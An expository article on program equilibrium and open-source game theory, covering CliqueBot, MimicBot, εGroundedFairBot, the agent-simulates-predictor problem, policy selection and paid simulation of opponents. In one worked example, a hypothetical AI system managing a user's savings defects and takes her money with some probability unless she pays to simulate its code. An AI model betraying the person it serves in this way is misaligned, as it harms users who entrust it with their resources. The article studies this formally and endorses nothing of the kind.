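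Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a program that compares behavior instead of code, cooperating if its opponent's text defines the same response rule as its own. Rice's theorem, a basic result about computation, rules out any general procedure for checking this.

Even if a program could test whether another program behaves identically to it, the test would give the wrong answer in some cases. Filan points out that the two differently worded programs in Oesterheld's example behave differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. The test would therefore classify them as different, even though they were written with the same aim.

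Two programs can also respond identically to every opponent and still act differently when they meet. A program that stores CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with that text responds to every opponent exactly as CliqueBot does, yet when the two meet, it cooperates and CliqueBot defects. Nakayama calls such programs self-sacrificing and proves that one exists for every kin-recognition player. A player only needs to know how the opponent will act against that player's own program, rather than the opponent's whole response rule.

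### Coping with opponents who are different

In a passage LaVictoire and colleagues quote, Binmore argued in 1987 that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently. Otherwise, rational players risk being like the bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore added that rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play.

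CliqueBot exploits one kind of bad play, since it defects against CooperateBot and collects 3, but only because it defects against everything except itself. Against an opponent that would have cooperated in return for cooperation, the same rule earns it 1 instead of 2. An extra space in the opponent's code is enough to cause this loss, and CliqueBot's author can't reasonably blame the opponent for it.

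No program can fully meet Binmore's demand if it means making the best reply to every opponent. If two CliqueBots have texts that differ by one space, a program can get 2 against either one only by being an exact copy of it, so no program can get 2 against both. Opponents that reward a particular text can make any program look bad, so it seems more reasonable to judge programs by how they do against opponents that respond to behaviour.

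Filan sees the same difficulty in decision theory, where a critic can always invent a situation that punishes people for using a particular theory. Oesterheld thinks most people would agree that the outcome should depend on what someone chooses, not on which theory they used, though he doubts this is enough to make a situation fair.

Later authors therefore designed programs whose moves depend on what the opponent does. εGroundedFairBot usually runs its opponent and copies the resulting move, while FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Programs that run their opponents treat two opponents the same if they act the same, which Cooper and colleagues see as an advantage. Spaces and the order of conditions then make no difference unless they change how the opponent acts.

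This advantage is usually called "robustness", but the term has no agreed formal definition. Barasz and colleagues call cooperation robust if it doesn't require the programs' source code to be exactly equal. A CliqueBot with a list of two acceptable texts would pass that test, yet they reject such lists as brittle, so they must mean something stronger. When Oesterheld and his co-authors presented their work at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they had not turned robustness into a solution concept. Oesterheld says that even "robust program equilibrium", the title of his paper, doesn't name a solution concept the way "Nash equilibrium" does.

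One difficulty is deciding which differences a program should tolerate. An extra space is harmless, but Oesterheld asks what to do about an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. With the standard payoffs, the occasional defections gain the opponent 0.05 on average. Defecting 2.5% of the time in return is enough to cancel that gain. Matching the opponent's 5% would also remove the incentive to deviate, as would CliqueBot's response of defecting 100% of the time, so the equilibrium condition doesn't determine how much punishment is right.

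## Why can simulating the opponent be useless to the player who does it?

CliqueBot only compares texts, so it never finds out what its opponent would do. The obvious way to find out is to run the opponent's program. MimicBot does this and copies the result:

```
MimicBot(opponent's text):
    run the opponent's program on my text
    output the move it outputs
```

MimicBot simulates its opponent and plays the same move, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also defects against CliqueBot, which defects because MimicBot's source code differs from its own. MimicBot never cooperates while its opponent defects. But the simulation may never finish, and even if it does, the player may be unable to benefit from the result.

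### When each program runs the other

Suppose both players submit MimicBot. Row's program starts by running Column's, which starts by running Row's, and so on. Each run starts another before outputting anything, so neither program ever outputs a move. The same happens with any two programs that start by running each other, even if their code differs.

Both programs would be copying each other as instructed if both cooperated or if both defected, and MimicBot has no step that chooses between these outcomes. If Column's program instead did the opposite of whatever Row's did, no pair of moves would satisfy both sets of instructions. So a referee couldn't solve the problem by filling in moves that fit the instructions.

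A time limit makes the programs halt, but they still can't both finish simulating each other. Simulating a program step by step takes at least as many steps as running it, plus at least one more to act on the result. If each program simulated the other to the end, each would take more steps than the other, which is impossible. At least one has to choose a move before its simulation has finished, and its author has to decide what that move should be.

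Suppose MimicBot stops simulating after a million steps and defects. Two copies would both reach the limit, defect, and get 1 each. If it cooperated at the limit instead, two copies would get 2 each, but a program that counted to two million and then output D would get 3 against it. Unequal limits don't help much either. If Row's MimicBot has a limit of a million steps and Column's has a limit of a billion, Column's can simulate Row's through to its default move and copy it, so Row's default decides both moves.

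One way to stop the regress is for a program to sometimes choose without running its opponent at all, as εGroundedFairBot does.

### When the best reply is always to defect

Now suppose that the opponent halts quickly, so a simulation always gives an answer. A player who wants the highest payoff might submit this program:

```
BestReplyBot(opponent's text):
    run the opponent's program on my text
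    if it outputs C: output D, because 3 is more than 2
    if it outputs D: output D, because 1 is more than 0
```

Both branches end in D, so BestReplyBot always defects, just as DefectBot does. An opponent that reads the code can see this without running it and has no reason to cooperate, so both players get 1, however fast BestReplyBot's computer is.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) defines the value of a simulation as the average payoff of a player who learns the other's move and makes the best reply, minus the best average payoff available without learning it. Suppose Column cooperates with probability q. Row's best reply to either move is to defect, so Row averages 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, with or without learning the move. The simulation is therefore worth nothing for any value of q, and a player who paid for it would be wasting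 money.

Simulation can be useful if the program is committed to some other rule. Suppose Row must choose a fixed move and knows that Column's program will learn this move and respond by a certain rule. There are four possible rules.

| Column's rule | Row's best move | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D | 3 | 0 |
| Copy Row's move | C | 2 | 2 |
| Do the opposite | D | 3 | 0 |
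| Always defect | D | 1 | 1 |

Copying, which Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT, is Column's best rule. But it requires Column's program to output C once it has determined that Row has cooperated, even though D would bring 3. A player who picks the best reply at that point can't follow this rule, and Row will anticipate this and defect. Against a program that would have cooperated anyway, copying earns Column one unit less than defecting would.

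A more careful program might try to find out whether the opponent rewards cooperation:

```
TesterBot(opponent's text):
    run the opponent's program on CooperateBot's text
    run the opponent's program on DefectBot's text
    if the results are C and then D: output C
    otherwise: output D
```

TesterBot works well against MimicBot. MimicBot passes the test, so TesterBot outputs C, and MimicBot runs TesterBot and outputs C too. TesterBot also defects against CooperateBot and collects 3. But two TesterBots defect against each other, because TesterBot defects against CooperateBot and so fails its own test. TesterBot is also easy to exploit. A program that cooperates only with CooperateBot's exact text passes the test, then defects against TesterBot and gets 3. The test shows how the opponent treats two other programs, but TesterBot's payoff depends on how the opponent treats TesterBot.

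### Learning one's own move in advance

If the opponent is an exact copy, a program that runs it on the same input is running itself, which leads back to the regress. Suppose instead that a device could correctly report the copy's move in advance. The program would then receive its own move before choosing it, and which reports could be correct would depend on how the program responds to them.

| How the program responds | Move if told C | Move if told D | Correct reports |
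|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates regardless | C | C | C |
| Makes the best reply | D | D | D |
| Does what the device reports | C | D | C or D |
| Does the opposite | D | C | None |

If a program always plays its best reply to the device's report, the only accurate report is that its copy will defect. If the device reported C, the program would defect to gain an extra unit, its copy would do the same, and the report would be false. If a program instead plays whatever move the device reports, either report would be true, so the report gives no reason to choose one move over the other.

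The last program in the table computes a prediction of its own move and then does the opposite, which is known as the diagonal step. No device can give the program a correct prediction of its own move. The standard proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same step.

Suppose there were a program Halts(p, x) that always stopped and correctly reported whether program p stops on input x. Anyone could then write this program:

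```
Contrary(p):
    if Halts(p, p) reports "stops": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts reports that the run stops, and it stops if Halts reports that the run doesn't. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what Halts was supposed to do.

The same argument applies to predicting moves. Suppose Predict(p, q) always stops and correctly gives the move that program p makes on reading q. A program could apply Predict to its own text and the opponent's, then output the opposite move. This program always stops, because Predict does, yet Predict is wrong about it. So even if every player must halt, no predictor can be right about all of them if they can include it in their own code. In a game with a restricted language, the referee may still be able to predict every program if none of them can run the referee's predictor.

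In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Vladimir Nesov points out that the same trick works against limited predictors that could really exist. The agent only needs enough computing power to work out what the predictor would conclude. For example, a predictor might run an agent for a thousand steps and guess D if the agent hasn't answered by then. An agent that simulates this predictor won't have answered within a thousand steps, so the predictor guesses D. The agent learns this from its simulation and plays C.

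The agent has made the predictor wrong, but this may not be a good idea. If the predictor is also its opponent and plays whatever it guesses, the agent has cooperated with a defector and gets 0. Some predictors only announce what they can prove. If their proof system is sound, a proved prediction can't be wrong, so the diagonal step leaves them with nothing to announce. As Nesov notes, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to arrange if neither player can predict how the other would react, so making all decisions unpredictable would hurt both.

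Agents that choose by proving what would follow from each move can use a version of the diagonal step, called the chicken rule, to avoid proving too early which move they will make.

### Agent simulates predictor

An updateless agent cooperates with an exact copy, and takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because it treats the copy's move or the predictor's prediction as depending on its own decision. The "agent simulates predictor" problem shows how extra computing power can undo this reasoning. Gary Drescher proposed the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev later formalized it.

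The predictor in this version is weak. It can't run the agent, and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The agent is powerful enough to run the predictor in full. The prizes are the usual thousand and million dollars. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. It runs the predictor and learns the verdict.
2. It treats the verdict as an established fact, which stays the same whichever action it considers.
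3. If the verdict is that it will take one box, taking both brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the verdict is that it will take both, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing.
4. So it takes both boxes.

The predictor can foresee, without running anything, that the agent will simulate it and then take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have treated the prediction as depending on its decision, taken one box, and got $1 million.

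The problem arises in the second step. The verdict depends on how the agent decides, because the predictor reached it by analyzing the agent. But the agent finds the verdict by executing the predictor's code line by line, and nothing in that calculation varies with the action the agent is considering. The agent therefore expects the same verdict whether it takes one box or two, and the only difference it sees between its options is the extra thousand.

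The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the opponent briefly inspects the other program, cooperates if it can verify that the program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. CooperateBot gets 2 against this opponent. A program that simulates the opponent and then makes the best reply gets 1, because the opponent detects that both of the program's branches end in D and therefore defects.

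### The demand game

The simulating player can also lose out in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game between a human and an updateless agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The paper credits the game to Slepnev, but a participant in the online discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* disputes this and claims to have invented it.

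The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works, but has heard that it predicts very well. The human concludes that the agent will foresee any number and adapt to it, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any larger number would leave it with nothing.

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
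| 10 | Any number | 10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Nine is the largest demand that leaves the agent a reason to give way. If neither player could predict the other, any pair of demands that adds up to 10 would be an equilibrium, including 5 and 5. Because the agent can predict the human's demand, they end up at the equilibrium that favors the human. In effect, the human moves first and the agent second, even though they write at the same time.

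The human has no such advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who knows the other's move defects either way. In the demand game, the best reply to a large demand is to ask for less. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post, shrinks the game to the numbers 0 to 3, of which only 1 and 2 are interesting choices. It treats writing 1 as cooperation and 2 as defection. A reader's reply points out that this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is the best reply to a player who is certain to defect. The game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

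The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to give the human this advantage. In the small game, a player who writes 1 is sure to get 1. If the simulator predicts correctly with probability p and otherwise makes the wrong reply, a player who writes 2 gets 2p on average, so writing 2 is better on average whenever p is above one half.

Another reply attributes the result to commitment. When a player is predictable, the other player can rule out some of their options, which has the same effect as a binding promise or threat. A rock resting on a car's accelerator would win at Chicken for this reason. The advantage disappears if both players are equally stubborn, so two players who each write 9 get nothing.

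### Are these problems fair?

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. One could blame the problem instead of the agent, since no decision theory can do well on problems designed to punish its users.

The fairness discussion opened with a question based on a test from the paper that introduced functional decision theory. Under this test, a problem is fair if the agent's payoff depends only on its decision or on predictions of that decision. Newcomb's problem passes, but "Agent simulates predictor" seems to fail, because its weak predictor can only predict agents up to a certain level of complexity. Two agents that would make the same choice could get different amounts of money only because one is harder to predict.

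One participant replied that the problem doesn't look impossible to solve, so there is little point in ruling it out by definition. The questioner suspected that an agent could only do well on it by doing badly on other problems. The participant answered that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faced and then use whichever decision theory suited it. That would avoid the trade-off in principle, but the agent would have to identify the problem before simulating the predictor, and the weak predictor would have to be able to follow that step too.

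Another participant had defined several classes of fair problems for updateless agents, one of them made up of programs with access to a halting oracle. None of the classes covered ordinary programs without an oracle, and "agent simulates predictor" fit none of them. A third participant suggested imagining a long series of these problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. It would eventually learn what the agent does, however complicated the agent's code, so only the agent's behaviour would matter. This seems right for the series, but the predictor's task is much harder in a single round, where it has no record to learn from and has to understand the agent's reasoning.

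Whether the situation is called fair matters less to someone choosing a program to submit. Opponents with limited ability to analyse code are common. If they can't understand a program, they don't know whether it will cooperate, so they have a good reason to treat it differently from one they can understand. An author who expects to meet such opponents does better with a program they can follow.

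### Choosing a policy before simulating

An agent could avoid the trap by deciding how to respond to the simulation before running it. Against the weak opponent, which cooperates only if it can foresee that the agent will cooperate, the agent has four possible policies.

| Move if the simulation returns C | Move if it returns D | Opponent's move | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | 2 |
| C | D | Depends on how the opponent reasons | 2 or 1 |
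| D | C | D | 0 |
| D | D | D | 1 |

The third policy does worst because the agent would defect if the opponent cooperated. The opponent therefore defects, and the agent cooperates and gets 0. The only policy that guarantees 2 is to cooperate whatever the simulation returns, and an agent that has adopted it doesn't need to run the simulation.

Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing policies in general, with a blackmail example. A researcher who can predict an artificial agent may release a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only once confident that the agent will pay. After the release, paying is cheaper than refusing. But an agent whose policy is to refuse doesn't face the virus, so refusing is the better policy. Soares and Fallenstein also point out that an agent that chooses policies can always pick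 one that responds to its observations in the normal way, so it loses nothing by considering the alternatives.

Setting observations aside isn't quite enough to solve "agent simulates predictor". The news that the virus is out is an observation, so an updateless agent ignores it when choosing a policy. But the agent can calculate the predictor's verdict without observing anything. If it finishes all its calculations before choosing a policy, it will already know the verdict when it chooses. To avoid this, it has to choose its policy before it has finished thinking.

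*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* formalises this idea. Its agent has beliefs about mathematical statements, and these beliefs improve the longer it calculates. The agent uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and outputs an action. The agent can therefore still benefit from calculating further if its early beliefs suggested that this would help.

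It is hard to decide how early the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses very early, it may not yet know that the predictor is reliable, so it has no reason to adopt a policy of taking one box. If it waits too long, it will have worked out the predictor's verdict. The right moment varies from problem to problem, because it depends on how hard it is to simulate the predictor and how hard it is to see that the predictor can be trusted.

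Choosing a policy early is also less helpful in the demand game. Suppose the agent adopts a policy of always writing 5. A human who knew this would write 5 too, but the human in the example knows only that the agent is a good predictor, so they would still write 9 and both would get nothing. If a fraction s of humans would notice the policy and write 5, while the rest would write 9, the agent would average 5s. If it instead gave way and all humans demanded 9, it would get 1. Always writing 5 is therefore better only if more than a fifth of humans would notice the policy and write 5.

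### Keeping the verdict unpredictable

Nesov suggests a different solution, which uses the diagonal step to stop the agent from learning the verdict too soon. In this version, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box. It predicts one-boxing if it finds a proof and two-boxing otherwise. If its proofs are sound, a prediction of one-boxing is always correct.

The agent also searches for proofs. If it proves within the first M steps of its search that the predictor will predict one-boxing, it takes both boxes. Taking both would make the prediction false, which is impossible, so an agent whose reasoning is sound can't find such a proof within M steps. It may still prove the conditional "if I take one box, the predictor will predict that I take one box." It can then compare its options and take one box for the million. If it does this early enough, the weak predictor may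 be able to follow its reasoning.

A reader, cousin_it, asked whether the predictor wouldn't just predict that this agent takes both boxes. Nesov replied that the rule is only meant to stop the agent from proving the verdict unconditionally. The predictor is still supposed to predict one-boxing, and the agent should be able to infer this by assuming that it takes one box.

Wei Dai, who helped originate updateless decision theory, found this answer unclear. If the predictor predicts one-boxing, running it and writing down each step produces a proof that it does, with a length proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks every proof up to a large enough length will find this one, and Dai didn't see how the diagonal step could prevent that without changing the verdict. Nesov answered that the agent stops before it gets that far, when it finds the proof of the conditional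 statement, and that M is very small compared with the number of steps the agent could take.

This answers the objection only if the conditional statement has a shorter proof than the verdict. The plan fails if the predictor is so simple that the agent can run it before finding a proof of the conditional statement. Even when the plan works, it does so because the agent leaves most of its computing power unused.

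Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world were opponents it should keep unpredictable. Nesov said that the post didn't offer a complete decision procedure, and suggested that an agent might keep all facts unpredictable, as long as it could still predict them by assuming that it took a particular action. Nesov thought that an event the agent can predict only in this way is a good candidate for an event it controls. Nesov left open the problem of formalising the proposal and proving that the agent takes one box and the predictor expects it to.

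The same distinction matters in the prisoner's dilemma. To cooperate for the right reason, an agent must be able to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. It doesn't need to know beforehand that the opponent will cooperate, and if it treats that as a fixed fact, it will defect.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Simulation is more useful in some other games, even to a player who always makes the best reply. Kovařík and colleagues take an ordinary two-player game and let one player give up an amount c of their payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the outcome of any randomising, and then make the best reply. The other player can't tell whether they have been simulated.

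In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage the money. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks away.

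Suppose Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run Bobble's code and see what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always cooperate. But if Bobble always cooperated, she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. There is an equilibrium in which both players randomise, and it follows from two conditions (in thousands of dollars):

- Alice must be indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating. If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting brings 25(1 − d) − 100d and simulating brings 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when d = 0.07.
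- Bobble must be indifferent between cooperating, which brings 25, and defecting, which brings 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. These are equal when she trusts blindly one time in six.

So Alice simulates five times in six, and Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
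|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 times in 6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5 times in 6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5 times in 6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Never | At least 20% | $0 | $0 |

When the cost of simulating falls, Bobble defects less often, but Alice simulates at the same rate. Her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the cost doesn't affect Bobble's payoffs. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists at any positive cost, so the option to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

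Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies when both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the player who might be simulated could openly commit to a move first. In such games, under a mild condition on ties, a small enough payoff deduction for simulating creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation. The prisoner's dilemma isn't such a game, because the best move to commit to is D, which still gives both players 1. The model also assumes that the simulating player always makes the best reply, which rules out MimicBot's promise to reward cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

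In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulating player can benefit from simulation. If Alice wins a dollar for guessing Bob's number and loses a dollar otherwise, Bob wants it to be as expensive as possible for Alice to simulate him.

Simulation can also hurt the player who has the option to use it, even when it is free. In the following game, the row player can simulate the column player.

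| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column does better with Left whatever Row does. Row's best reply is Down, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1. If Row simulates Column, Left leads to Down and gives Column 1, while Right leads to Up and gives Column 2. If Column expects Row to simulate, Column therefore chooses Right, and Row gets only 1. When simulation is free, this is an equilibrium, because Row can't gain by not simulating. As with the agent in the demand game, Row's ability to respond to the other player's move lets that player choose which response to provoke.

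In another example, the ability to simulate leaves both players worse off. One player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The other would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess leads to prison, so without simulation the first player has no reason to try to steal the money. If simulating the second player takes little effort, the first player can learn the password and take everything. The second player foresees this and turns down the proposal.

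In some games, both players gain from simulation only if its cost is neither too low nor too high. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the deal would be unfair to the simulating player without any simulation, and unfair to the other player if simulation always took place. Either player can walk away, so the cost must be low enough that the first player sometimes simulates, but high enough that they don't always do so.

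## Can simulation be made to stop and still support cooperation?

MimicBot never finishes against its own copy because every run starts another. Oesterheld solves this by having each run occasionally cooperate without simulating anything. The resulting program is εGroundedFairBot, where ε is a small probability such as 0.05:

```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent's text):
    with probability ε: output C
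    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program on my text
        output the move it outputs
```

Suppose both players submit this program. Row's program usually runs Column's, which usually runs Row's, and so on, but each run has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The chance of at least k nested simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Summing these chances over k ≥ 1 gives the average number of simulations, (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.05 the average is 19, although about one chain in a hundred has 90 or more.

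The innermost run outputs C, the run that started it copies that move, and the copying continues up to the real program. Two εGroundedFairBots therefore always cooperate, however small ε is. MimicBot's instructions were consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the ε step ensures cooperation. If that step output D instead, two copies would always defect.

The players don't need to choose the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that one of them can set it to zero, so MimicBot cooperates with εGroundedFairBot even though MimicBot never halts against itself. The note also shows that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

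### Why cooperation is the best reply

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability c when it reads εGroundedFairBot. εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated move, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c in total. With the standard payoffs, a player gets 1 for defecting, plus 2 if the other player cooperates. The opponent therefore averages

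(1 − c) + 2[ε + (1 − ε)c] = 1 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε).

When ε is below 1/2, this rises with c and reaches its maximum of 2 at c = 1. No program can get more than 2 against εGroundedFairBot, and a second εGroundedFairBot gets exactly 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 for the payoffs Oesterheld uses (4, 3, 1 and 0).

The argument works because the opponent's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't be written to cooperate in one and defect in the other. If it randomises, it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, but it is just as likely to do the reverse.

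εGroundedFairBot isn't unexploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A smaller ε makes this rarer but lengthens the chain of simulations when two εGroundedFairBots meet.

| ε | Average simulations between two εGroundedFairBots | DefectBot gets | εGroundedFairBot gets against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
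| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

It also cooperates with CooperateBot, and gets 2 where defecting would have brought 3.

### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

Oesterheld compares εGroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game corresponds to the last.

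The same method works for any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move, and for games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The player chooses an opening move and a response rule, usually written π. With probability ε, the program makes the opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and applies π to the result. Oesterheld calls such a program an εGroundedπBot.

The response rule could forgive some defections. Suppose the program cooperates with probability g after a simulated defection and always cooperates after simulated cooperation. If the opponent cooperates instead of defecting, the program's chance of cooperating rises by (1 − ε)(1 − g). The opponent gains 2(1 − ε)(1 − g) from this on average and gives up 1 by cooperating, so it still does best to cooperate as long as (1 − ε)(1 − g) is at least 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the program can forgive up to 47% of simulated defections.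 Oesterheld suggests to Filan that in games with several degrees of cooperation, a program might respond a little more cooperatively than its opponent just did, in the hope of moving both towards a better outcome.

A program built this way is as exploitable as the strategy it came from. Exploitability is how much more an opponent can get than the player using the strategy. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat falls 3 behind in the first round and no further. If the repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, it lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the gap is 3ε per round. In the program game, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε and εGroundedFairBot gets 1 − ε, which is also a gap of 3ε.

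### Wasted computation

Filan finds the long chains wasteful, since two εGroundedFairBots go back and forth many times to reach an answer that was certain from the start. The delay can also make other programs defect against them. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, gives the example of BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot can time out against εGroundedFairBot and defect, even though it would have cooperated with a faster program that made the same moves.

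Oesterheld's remedy is to analyse the two programs before running them. If both are εGroundedπBots, one random draw can determine how deep the chain of simulations would have gone. The program then starts with the opening move of the last program in that chain and applies the two players' response rules alternately until it reaches its own move. For two εGroundedFairBots, the opening move is C and both rules copy the move they are given, so the program can output C without simulating anything.

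To use this shortcut, a program must recognise its opponent's code, as CliqueBot does. If it can't, it can run the opponent instead and reach the same answer more slowly.

### Why two simulations are too many

A program that responds only to the opponent's last move can't use many well-known strategies. "Win-stay, lose-switch" repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' last moves. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for ever, so it needs the whole history. In a game with three players, each program would also benefit from simulating both of the others.

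But if every run starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, the average number of runs is multiplied by 2(1 − ε) at each level, so it grows whenever ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the tenth level has about 613 runs on average.

The programs may also never halt. Let h be the chance that a run halts. A run halts if it chooses a move immediately, which has probability ε, or if it starts two simulations and both halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and h is the smaller one when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the programs halt about 5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that halting is not certain if each run starts more than one simulation on average.

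Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating one other player at random. In a three-player dilemma that Cooper and colleagues describe, each player can either give 1 to everyone, including themselves, or keep 2. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates a random opponent and copies its move. If one player instead defects with probability q, each of the others ends up defecting with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). On average, the defector gains q from its own defection and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) from the others' defections, so defecting doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/3.

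This works because the other players punish a defector by defecting too, so they don't need to know who started it. In another game from Cooper and colleagues, two players can each give 3 to everyone or keep 8, and a third player can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Suppose the third player's program simulates one of the two, and the simulated player defects. That player may have defected first or may be punishing the other for defecting, so the third player doesn't know whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of simulation probabilities solves this problem.

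### Stopping every simulation together

In the solution that Cooper and colleagues propose, all the simulations stop at the same point. They treat a randomising program as a deterministic one that receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. A program that runs another program can then choose which list to give it. In the first version, all the real programs receive the same list:

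```
CorrelatedBot(all programs' texts, shared random list):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for k = T, T − 1, ..., 1:
        run every program, including mine, on the list without its first k numbers
        add their moves to the history
    output my strategy's move after this history
```

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, so T is 3. With the first three numbers removed, the list begins with 0.02, and every program makes its opening move. With the first two removed, it begins 0.88, 0.02, and every program responds to one round of history. With only the first removed, every program responds to two rounds, which produces the third. The real programs have the full list and respond to all three rounds. A program can't determine from its list whether another program has already removed numbers, so it can't determine whether it is in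 the real game.

Each simulation has a smaller T than the run that started it, so no chain of simulations is longer than T. The simulations still multiply, but most are repeats. With two players and T = 19, running one program involves 3¹⁹ runs, or more than a billion, but only 38 different simulations. If the programs store and reuse each result, the average running time is finite. Otherwise, it is infinite when ε is small.

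DiGiovanni and Clifton published a similar solution in 2023, in which a shared device signals all programs at the same depth to stop together. Their solution requires programs to reveal the probability of each move, while Cooper and colleagues' programs observe only the moves.

With a shared list, programs can use any repeated-game strategy, including grim trigger. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If a plan gives every player strictly more than their punishment level, the programs can sustain its payoffs with a small enough ε. The plan may have players coordinate their random choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, this covers the unequal bargain in which Row cooperates 60% of the time and Column always cooperates. It also covers any plan that uses a shared coin toss and gives both players more than 1 on average.

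The programs may have private random numbers too, but the folk theorem relies on strategies that punish a program for reading them. Otherwise, a player could make one random choice in a simulation and a different one in the real game. It would be fairer to punish a program only if its move depends on the private numbers, but no algorithm can determine this in general. Filan objects that a player's private randomness seems to be their own business. Oesterheld agrees that this is reasonable and gives the example of a player choosing a password. If the player can use only shared random numbers, everyone else can work out the password, and only the threat of punishment stops them from using it.

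The players also have to agree on which public source of random numbers to use and how to read it. Oesterheld accepts this drawback, which the original εGroundedπBot didn't have. Programs with different values of ε still halt, but their interaction no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game.

If there is no public source, the programs can make a shared list by combining random numbers that the players wrote into them, as Fortnow's programs do. But a program can hold only finitely many numbers, so there is a largest possible T. A program that reached it could not be in a simulation, so it could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that a long enough list would make this very hard to exploit.

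### When each program has its own random numbers

Suppose each program has only a private list, which it also gives to the programs it simulates. Each program then simulates a consistent history, but the histories differ between programs. One program may simulate everyone punishing a defector, while another simulates everyone having cooperated throughout.

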